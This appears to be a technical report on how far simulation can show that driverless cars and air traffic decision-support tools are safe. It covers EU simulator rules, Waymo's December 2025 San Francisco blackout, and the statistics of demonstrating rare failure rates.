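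Testers can measure the miss rate for a particular tool by testing the monitor on the kinds of traffic and weather they kept out of the training data and on the faults they injected in the replica. They also need to check that the misses don't cluster in the conditions where the tool's advice is worst. A monitor that misses 36% of unfamiliar inputs may be good enough if the tool handles most of the missed inputs well, but it is much less useful if they are all thunderstorms that the tool handles badly.

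## Driverless cars: legal conditions on simulators, and a city blackout

Testing faults on a replica works only if the replica behaves like the real system. Aviation has no detailed standard for showing this in a simulation of air traffic, but European law has one for driverless cars. It sets out when a manufacturer may use simulated tests as evidence that the cars are safe. Driverless cars steer and brake for themselves, so they are not decision-support systems, but testers of a tool for air traffic controllers could follow most of the same steps.

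Driverless cars sometimes send requests for advice to human staff. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars sent requests at once that the staff couldn't keep up, and some cars blocked the streets while they waited for a response.

### What a manufacturer has to show

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that carry passengers or goods without a driver in a set area or along a fixed route, and cars that park themselves. An authority has to approve each type of driving system. The manufacturer can support its application with simulated tests if it shows that the simulator is credible.

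It starts by stating what the tests are meant to show and what the simulator's assumptions and limits are. The credibility assessment then defines "the envelope in which the virtual tool can be used". For example, a simulator might qualify for braking tests but not for testing whether cameras detect pedestrians at night.

The manufacturer must also keep every version of the simulator that produced evidence, trace each result to its version and settings, and document the data used to check and tune the models. If a model uses random numbers, the manufacturer must be able to repeat a run exactly, as the search for ACAS X failures did with its seeds. Without these records, nobody could tell whether an old result still holds after a change to the tyre model.

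The simulator's output then has to match physical tests. The manufacturer chooses what to compare, such as speeds, detection rates or the moment the brakes engage, and how closely the values must agree. The regulation sets no figure, but the manufacturer has to show that its tolerance suits the purpose of the test. This makes sense, because an error of half a metre matters more in a parking space than on an empty motorway. However, the authority has to notice when a manufacturer's tolerance is too generous.

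Next, the manufacturer estimates how uncertain the results are, given the uncertainty in its data, parameters and model structure. It tries to separate chance variation from lack of knowledge, which further measurements can reduce. If the results are too uncertain, it has to add safety margins.

All of this goes into a "simulation handbook" for the authority to assess. The authority may also run physical tests, but it doesn't have to, so the assessment depends heavily on whether its staff know enough about simulation to challenge the handbook.

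One condition requires the comparisons to be broad enough that the simulator "will perform in the same manner" in scenarios they don't cover. A manufacturer can make this more likely by comparing more scenarios, but the condition seems impossible to meet in full, because no finite set of comparisons can guarantee how the simulator will perform in the rest.

### The rules in late 2026

These conditions still apply. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the regulation in March 2026 but didn't change the part on simulators. It added tests for self-parking cars so that manufacturers could sell unlimited numbers of them, instead of at most 1,500 of each type a year.

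In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two matching texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and a Global Technical Regulation, because some countries approve vehicles before sale and others let manufacturers certify their own. New UN regulations normally take effect at least six months after the UN formally notifies member countries, so No. 185 was probably not yet in force in early December.

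According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), both texts rely less on fixed tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of vehicles in use and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) describes a requirement to combine simulation with track and real-road tests. The guidance on interpreting the rules was still a draft in the spring, and a revised version was expected in September, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

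An earlier UN regulation covers driver assistance, which is closer to decision support because a person still drives. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, includes an annex on the credibility of simulators, so lawmakers have already applied this approach to systems that work with a human operator.

### Stopping distances on dry and wet roads

An invented example shows how a comparison can limit what a simulator is good for. A manufacturer wants to use simulated tests to show that its car stops in time for obstacles. Before the comparison, it decides that measured stopping distances may be at most 5% longer than simulated ones. The simulator calculates the distance as

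$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t$ is a half-second delay before the brakes work, $\mu$ is the friction between tyres and road, and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. It uses a friction of 0.8 for dry roads and 0.6 for wet ones. Engineers then brake the real car ten times in each condition and take the average:

| Road | Speed | Simulated distance | Measured distance | Measured distance is longer by |
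|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 30 km/h | 8.6 m | 8.8 m | 2% |
| Dry | 50 km/h | 19.2 m | 19.6 m | 2% |
| Dry | 70 km/h | 33.8 m | 34.5 m | 2% |
| Wet | 30 km/h | 10.1 m | 10.4 m | 3% |
| Wet | 50 km/h | 23.3 m | 28.9 m | 24% |
| Wet | 70 km/h | 41.8 m | 60.3 m | 44% |

The simulator is accurate enough on dry roads between 30 and 70 km/h. On wet roads it is accurate enough only at 30 km/h, and the engineers would need more measurements to find the speed between 30 and 50 km/h at which it stops being reliable. If a pedestrian steps onto a wet road 26 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the simulated car stops nearly three metres short, while the real one hits the pedestrian at about 18 km/h.

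No single value for wet friction fixes this, because tyres have less time to push water aside at higher speeds and so lose grip. Lowering it to about 0.45 gives the right distance at 50 km/h, but the simulator then predicts 12.1 metres at 30 km/h instead of 10.4, and 52.8 metres at 70 km/h instead of 60.3. The simulator needs a model in which friction falls with speed, and the engineers should check that model against measurements they didn't use to tune it.

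They could instead add 50% to every simulated distance on wet roads. That would cover all three wet measurements, but perhaps not deeper water or worn tyres. Until they have a better model, they can use the simulator to choose wet-road cases for the test track, but not as evidence that the car stops in time on wet roads at 50 km/h or more.

Averaging the errors could have hidden the problem. If 95 of 100 comparisons had been on dry roads with a 2% error, and the other five on wet roads with a 44% error, the average would have been about 4%, which is within the limit.

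Even the dry-road results support only claims about braking. They don't show that the simulated cameras detect a pedestrian when the real ones would.

### EASA's proposals for aviation

EASA put detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation out for consultation in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that the specifications cover systems that learn from data, including those that assist people or work with them as a team. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed further guidance that also covers reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and advanced automation that may run with no person present. Comments on that proposal closed in August.

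In its September 2026 summary of this work, EASA says that developers need representative data, and suggests that authorities ask whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case situations as well as normal ones. Unlike the vehicle regulation, it sets no separate conditions for simulated data. Much of the evidence on abnormal situations will have to come from simulators, because recordings contain so few of them. Conditions for simulated data matter even more with reinforcement learning, since the software usually learns in a simulator too and, like Project Bluebird's Mallard agent, needs testing in a different one.

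Both the vehicle regulation and EASA's guidance use the idea of an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work. For a car, this might be certain streets in daylight without snow. In aviation, developers also use the domain to decide which training data to collect, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026).

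Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, write that EASA's current guidelines require developers to demonstrate complete coverage of this domain. This is difficult because ten conditions, such as wind, visibility and traffic density, with five possible values each, would give nearly ten million combinations. Developers have to decide which of these they can treat as similar, and a wrong decision leaves a gap that won't appear in the coverage figure.

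The system may also leave its domain during use. Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, read certification guidance as requiring monitoring of the surroundings during operation, including a check that they match the training data. The same kind of monitor could warn a traffic manager of unfamiliar inputs, though it can miss some.

Cars and aircraft differ most in what happens after such a warning. A car can usually stop, reaching what the vehicle regulation calls a minimal risk condition, a "stable and stopped state" that reduces the risk of a crash. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so when a controller's tool leaves its domain, the controller has to carry on without it. Being able to stop seems to make the car's problem much easier, but many cars stopping at once can cause trouble.

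### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo, a sister company of Google, was running driverless taxis there. The taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a taxi also sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer.

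Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the worker doesn't take control of the car. The person advises and the software acts, which reverses the usual arrangement in decision support. The EU regulation, which doesn't apply in California, allows something similar. A remote operator may confirm a manoeuvre that a stationary vehicle proposes, but may not drive the vehicle.

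Waymo (2026) described that day in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. The city's transport agency replied on behalf of the emergency services in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic signals fail |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo's own sites lose power, and it starts to recall cars |
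| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests to remote staff rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a stationary Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking a fire crew |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | Reports of problems with driverless cars peak |

Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the others, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. SFCTA also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops as cars.

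Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, but it gave no figure for a normal Saturday. The city's records offer a rough comparison, with 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, against six the Saturday before. The city thinks 42 is too low because its staff were too busy to record everything. It also accepts that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

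Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was also overloaded. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor finally contacted Waymo directly.

The cars handled most dark signals well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. He is mostly right, but the cars' software determined when they requested help and where they waited.

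Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* argues that the jams show why the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. The EU's definition has a similar weakness. A car that stops in a junction may reduce its own crash risk while blocking an ambulance.

### Why help that works for one car can fail for a fleet

A tester who simulates one car at a time could miss the delays a blackout may cause, when hundreds of cars need the same few remote workers. If one car meets a dark traffic signal, a remote worker answers within seconds and the car drives on. The tester could repeat this 10,000 times and find no problem, as long as the simulated worker is always free.

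Suppose $c$ remote workers serve $N$ cars. Each request takes $s$ minutes of a worker's time, and each car drives for $T$ minutes between requests. Ignoring chance variation, the average wait for a worker is

$$W = \frac{Ns}{c} - T - s$$

or zero if this is negative. In an invented example, 20 workers take one minute per request, and during a blackout each car needs help after every 20 minutes of driving:

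| Cars in the fleet | Requests per minute if nobody had to wait | Average wait | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | None | 5 |
| 400 | 19 | None | 19 |
| 800 | 38 | 19 minutes | 400 |
| 1,600 | 76 | 59 minutes | 1,200 |

A fleet of 400 cars copes, but in a fleet of 800, half the cars are standing still. A company that had experienced blackouts with the smaller fleet would have had little warning of this. Something similar may have happened to Waymo, which says that its approach had worked in smaller outages and that it introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment.

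The staffing in the example looks generous on an ordinary day. If each of the 800 cars asks for help once every four hours, only three or four workers are busy at a time. If the cars needed help independently of each other, the chance of more than 20 needing it at once would be less than one in ten billion. But a power cut makes them all need help together, so assuming independence here is the same mistake as assuming that identical backups fail independently.

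Waymo's cars use machine learning, but a conventional program with the same rule would have caused the same queue. Controllers' tools could cause the same problem. If a storm makes a tool hand back difficult cases in every sector of a control center, one supervisor may get 15 calls for help at once. The power-grid contests limited how often one agent could request help, but not how many agents could request it from the same operator.

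### What Waymo changed, and what it still has to test

Waymo now gets an automatic alert when requests about dark signals surge. In the 800-car example, about 160 cars would be standing still ten minutes after the signals failed, and about 370 after 55 minutes, which is roughly how long Waymo took to suspend service after requests surged. An early alert therefore helps, but suspending service doesn't clear the streets, because the cars still have to pass dark signals to reach their depots. On 20 December, some of Waymo's sites had lost power too.

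Waymo can also mark a region as having a blackout, so that its cars ask for help less often. A Waymo director said that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). In the example, halving the requests would remove the queue just as well as doubling the staff.

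But it also removes a human check when the streets are most chaotic, so Waymo needs to show that its cars cross dark junctions as safely without that check. The regional marking is also a new input shared by every car in the region, so an error in it would reach all of them. Testers should try markings that arrive late, cover the wrong districts or remain after the power returns.

According to SFCTA, Waymo told a city hearing in March that it had also increased training for staff who answer the emergency line and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the company has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Waymo declined to say how many assistants it has per car or when it would increase its capacity, so outsiders can't work out how large a surge it could now handle.

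Neither Waymo's December account nor its filing mentions a simulation in which cars across the whole fleet need help from the same remote staff at once. More realistic scenes, including those made with generative AI, wouldn't fill this gap by themselves. They can test whether a car recognises a dark signal in heavy rain, but in San Francisco Waymo had too few people to answer the cars' requests. A simulation would reveal this shortage only if it included the other cars, a limited number of workers and the time each answer takes.

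Such a simulation could be fairly crude. It would need a street map, a few hundred cars, and queues for remote help and the emergency line, but no detailed camera images. Testers would switch off the signals district by district and increase the number of cars until the waits became unacceptable. They would record the longest waits and how often a stationary car blocked a fire engine.

Waymo's logs from 20 December could be used to check the simulation against reality, as with stopping distances. The simulation should reproduce the surge from about 5 p.m., including how long the cars waited and where they stopped. San Francisco can't run this check itself, because Waymo treats the detailed data as confidential. At first Waymo also withheld the total number of stops, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported, but it released that figure three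 weeks later.

A good match would support using the simulation for similar power cuts, but not for an earthquake that also damaged roads and the mobile network. Cars might then be unable to send a request at all. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

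San Francisco has asked the state to be more specific and require each company to have an emergency plan that matches the size of its fleet, update it as the fleet grows, and rehearse it with the city's emergency services, on the road if necessary. Rehearsals would test assumptions that the simulation cannot check, such as how quickly extra staff start work and whether anyone answers the emergency line.

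## How much simulated traffic a claim about accident rates needs

A crude simulation can show that a blackout would stop a large fleet of driverless cars, because the jam forms in nearly every run. Showing that a failure is extremely rare takes far more simulation. Meyer, Gaunitz and Fricke (2014), in *Accelerated Risk Analysis in ATM*, cite an air traffic safety target of at most 1.55 accidents per 100 million operating hours. A test would have to run for about 22,000 years without an accident to show with 95% confidence that a system meets this target.

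### Three divided by the rate

Suppose accidents happen independently, at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. If we divide $T$ hours into $n$ short steps, each step has a chance of about $\lambda T/n$ of containing an accident. The chance that none of them does is

$$\left(1 - \frac{\lambda T}{n}\right)^n \approx e^{-\lambda T}$$

and the approximation becomes exact as the steps get shorter. For 95% confidence, the test has to be long enough that a system exactly at the limit would get through it without an accident only 5% of the time:

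$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad T = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

With $\lambda$ at 1.55 per 100 million hours, $T$ is 193 million hours, or about 22,000 years. If the target counts each aircraft's hours separately, a simulated sector with 20 aircraft accumulates 20 aircraft-hours every hour, but the test still takes about 1,100 years.

Good systems often fail this test. A system with half the permitted accident rate has a 78% chance of at least one accident in 193 million hours, and even one with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 26% chance. Testers could decide beforehand to allow one accident, but they would then need 306 million hours.

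### Why ordinary testing can't reach such rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight control program that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that testing one copy would take over a million years on average to produce the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years.

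They also considered whether engineers could fix bugs until the program was reliable enough, then predict its failure rate from the trend. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. For an observer with no other evidence, a program that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing will survive another $t$ hours with probability

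$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 hours without one is only 50%. Debugging also has diminishing returns, because testing finds the most frequent faults first. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

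Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, which is close to the 275 million. But Waymo drove these miles after putting the cars into service, so they couldn't have justified the decision to start. The miles also accumulated over years, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that testing supports a reliability claim only for the software version tested.

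Claims about more common events need far fewer miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers, based on about 50 million driverless miles. In air traffic control, testers could count runway incursions, where an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it shouldn't be. Meyer and colleagues cite a ratio of 100 incursions to one collision, so counting incursions would cut the hours needed by a factor of 100. But this works only if a new tool leaves the ratio unchanged. A tool that prevents routine incursions but distracts controllers from the most dangerous ones would look safer than it is.

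### Importance sampling

Testers can also make the causes of a rare failure more common in the simulation, then correct the results for the increase. In a hypothetical example, a collision warning system fails only when its sensor drops out and the pilot responds late. Dropouts happen in 1 in 10,000 encounters and late responses in 1 in 1,000. If the two are independent, they happen together in 1 in 10 million encounters.

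If testers drew encounters at these natural rates, they would need about 960 million to estimate the failure rate to within 20%. With importance sampling, the simulation instead gives each problem a 50% chance, so a quarter of the runs fail. Each failure then gets a weight, which is its assumed real probability divided by its probability in the simulation:

$$w = \frac{1/10{,}000}{1/2} \times \frac{1/1{,}000}{1/2} = \frac{4}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

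About 250 of 1,000 runs fail. Multiplying 250 by the weight and dividing by 1,000 gives the true rate of 1 in 10 million. About 300 runs are enough to estimate that rate to within 20%.

Now suppose that a dropout distracts the pilot, so that 1 in 10 responses during a dropout is late, though the overall share of late responses is still 1 in 1,000. The true failure rate is then 1 in 100,000, which is 100 times higher. But the simulation still treats the two problems as independent, so its estimate doesn't change:

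| Runs | Estimated failures per 10 million encounters (95% range) | True number |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.98 to 1.02 | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.998 to 1.002 | 100 |

The estimated accident rate has sampling error from the limited number of runs and model error from wrong assumptions in the simulator. Adding runs reduces only the sampling error, so an estimate from a flawed simulator can look more precise while still being wrong. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) offers an estimator with a guaranteed accuracy after a finite number of samples, but such a guarantee doesn't cover model error.

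Testers couldn't find the mistake from separate records of dropouts and late responses, because only 1 in 100 late responses happens during a dropout. They have to look at how often responses are late during dropouts. If 1 in 10 is, a human-in-the-loop trial with 29 staged dropouts has a 95% chance of including at least one late response. The testers could then correct the weight to 4 in 100,000 and reuse their existing runs.

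Confirming that the two problems are independent is much harder. To show that at most 1 in 1,000 responses during a dropout is late, testers would need about 3,000 dropouts without a late response. Observing that many dropouts in ordinary operation would take 30 million encounters, as many as a direct test of the failure rate would need.

Butler and Finelli gave the same warning about backup programs written by separate teams. If each of two programs fails once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10 billion hours. The true figure might be once in 10 million hours, but a century of testing would probably include no joint failures. In an experiment they describe, researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently.

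### Accelerated tests with people

Manufacturers speed up some tests by overstressing their products. They might run lamps at several high temperatures, record how soon the lamps fail, and extrapolate the results to normal temperature. Meyer and colleagues want to do the same with air traffic controllers, using time pressure as the stress. They cite research in which time pressure made errors 14 times as likely.

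They tried this on three students with ten hours of training, who controlled simulated traffic on the ground and runways at Frankfurt airport. Each student raced a computer controller that handled the same traffic. A clock showed the student's lead, and losing the lead set off an unpleasant alarm and added two aircraft. When the computer's reaction time fell from 30 to 20 seconds, all three students had more runway incursions per take-off clearance, though some reacted much more strongly than others. The team didn't extrapolate back to normal conditions, so the trial supports only the first half of the method.

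The second half assumes that the load multiplies the system's true accident rate and the permitted rate by the same factor. Suppose time pressure makes errors 14 times as common with today's equipment, so the testers raise the permitted error rate 14-fold. A new tool helps most when controllers are busy, so with the tool errors become only five times as common. If controllers using the tool make errors at twice the permitted rate in normal conditions, they will make them at ten times that permitted rate under pressure. The raised limit is 14 times the normal one, so the tool passes easily despite exceeding the limit in normal conditions.

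Testers also have to choose a curve for the extrapolation. If controllers make 2 errors per 100 hours at twice the normal load and 8 at three times the normal load, an exponential curve and a power law both fit the measurements exactly, but the exponential predicts 0.5 errors per 100 hours at normal load and the power law predicts 0.19. Meyer and colleagues accept that no established model relates accidents to stress in people. A controller who misses a conflict on a quiet night may also be making a kind of error that is less common in heavy traffic.

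Even if the assumptions hold, a 14-fold increase in accidents would still require 14 million hours of simulated traffic, down from 193 million. Counting incursions as well as accidents would reduce the requirement to 138,000 hours, but most human-in-the-loop studies run for a few hundred hours at most.

Acceleration suits software even less. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software failures come from specific combinations of events rather than too much of some identifiable stress. In 2023, for example, a flight plan stopped both NATS processors because it contained an unusual pair of waypoints, and traffic volume had nothing to do with it.

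### Adding evidence from before the test

The zero-failure formula does not use anything the testers knew beforehand. A Bayesian argument starts with a prior, an estimate of how likely each possible failure rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. This can shorten the test, but *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that the conclusion depends heavily on the prior when a test produces few or no failures.

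*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a more cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as being 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The calculation uses the most pessimistic prior that fits this belief.

For the air traffic target, suppose the assessor has confidence $c$ that the true accident rate is at most a tenth of the permitted rate $\lambda$. In the most pessimistic prior, the rate is exactly a tenth of $\lambda$ with probability $c$, and otherwise just above $\lambda$. After $T$ hours without an accident, the confidence that the system meets the target is

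$$\frac{c\,e^{-0.1\lambda T}}{c\,e^{-0.1\lambda T} + (1-c)\,e^{-\lambda T}}$$

Setting this to 95% gives the length of the test:

| Confidence before the test | Accident-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 211 million |
| 80% | 112 million |
| 90% | 54 million |
| 94% | 14 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who is already 94% confident still needs about 1,600 years of testing to reach 95%. Nearly all the confidence therefore has to come from evidence other than testing, such as mathematical proofs or the developer's record with similar systems.

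A developer's record of success supports only limited confidence in its next system. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after $n$ successes in $n$ similar projects, an observer who started with no opinion should expect the next project to succeed with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. To reach 94%, the developer would need 15 earlier systems that had all been shown to meet the target. They conclude that combining different kinds of evidence helps, but still doesn't provide enough confidence.

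*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (August 2026) proposes counting failure-free operation in one environment as evidence in another, but at a reduced weight. The FAA could treat SMART's record around Washington this way when assessing the system for other centers, although someone would still have to justify the weight.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that records without enough detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. For example, a log might count a warning system's errors without distinguishing missed alerts from false ones.

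### Bounding the gap between simulator and reality

Computers have made very long simulated tests practical. Project Bluebird's digital twin runs a sector at about 50 times real speed, so 1,000 copies could simulate 193 million hours in just over five months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that such long tests remove much of the old statistical obstacle. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment can be trusted, including whatever is used to check that results are correct.

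That doubt limits how much confidence any number of runs can give. Suppose testers think a tool has a 50% chance of meeting its target. They also see a 10% chance that, if it doesn't, the simulator would hide every accident. After unlimited simulation without an accident, their confidence can rise only to

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 91\%$$

To reach 95%, they would have to reduce the 10% to about 5%, and more runs on the same simulator can't do that.

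Researchers have been trying to measure the gap between simulation and real driving directly. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies on simulators for automated driving. Only 61 measured more than one of what the sensors perceive, how the system drives, how the vehicle moves, and how safe the outcome is. A more realistic camera image doesn't by itself show that a car would pass or fail the same tests on a real road.

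Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, correct simulated results with real ones. They run some tests both in reality and in the simulator, and many more in the simulator alone. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the paired results, then even with unlimited simulation the testers still need a share of

$$1 - \rho^2$$

of the real tests they would otherwise have run. At a correlation of 0.9, 19 real tests can do the work of 100. This is a substantial saving for average measures such as typical braking distance, but Luo and colleagues don't apply it to rare, extreme results. For accidents, the paired tests would almost certainly contain none, so testers couldn't measure the correlation.

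*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the simulator's error in every situation, including unmeasured ones, with a stated probability. This requires the error to change smoothly between situations. If the simulated height of an aircraft is wrong by at most 50 feet at every measured speed, and the error changes by at most 1 foot per knot, then the error is at most 60 feet at a speed 10 knots from the nearest measured one. Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for an aircraft's motion, but not for software that fails on one particular flight plan.

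*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) divides the gap between simulation and reality into differences in how situations start and differences in how they develop. It relates the size of the gap to the remaining safety margin and the number of real trials needed. It measures both differences by total variation distance, the largest possible difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event. This is a natural way to bound model error because the real failure rate can exceed the simulated one by at most that distance.

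For very rare failures, though, the distance between the simulator's assumptions and reality has to be extremely small. In the dropout example, the simulator assumed that dropouts and late responses were independent, when a dropout in fact made late responses 100 times as likely. The distance is about 1 in 50,000, so the simulator would be excellent for most purposes. But with that bound, the real failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 50,000, so the bound can't support a claim of 1 in 10 million.
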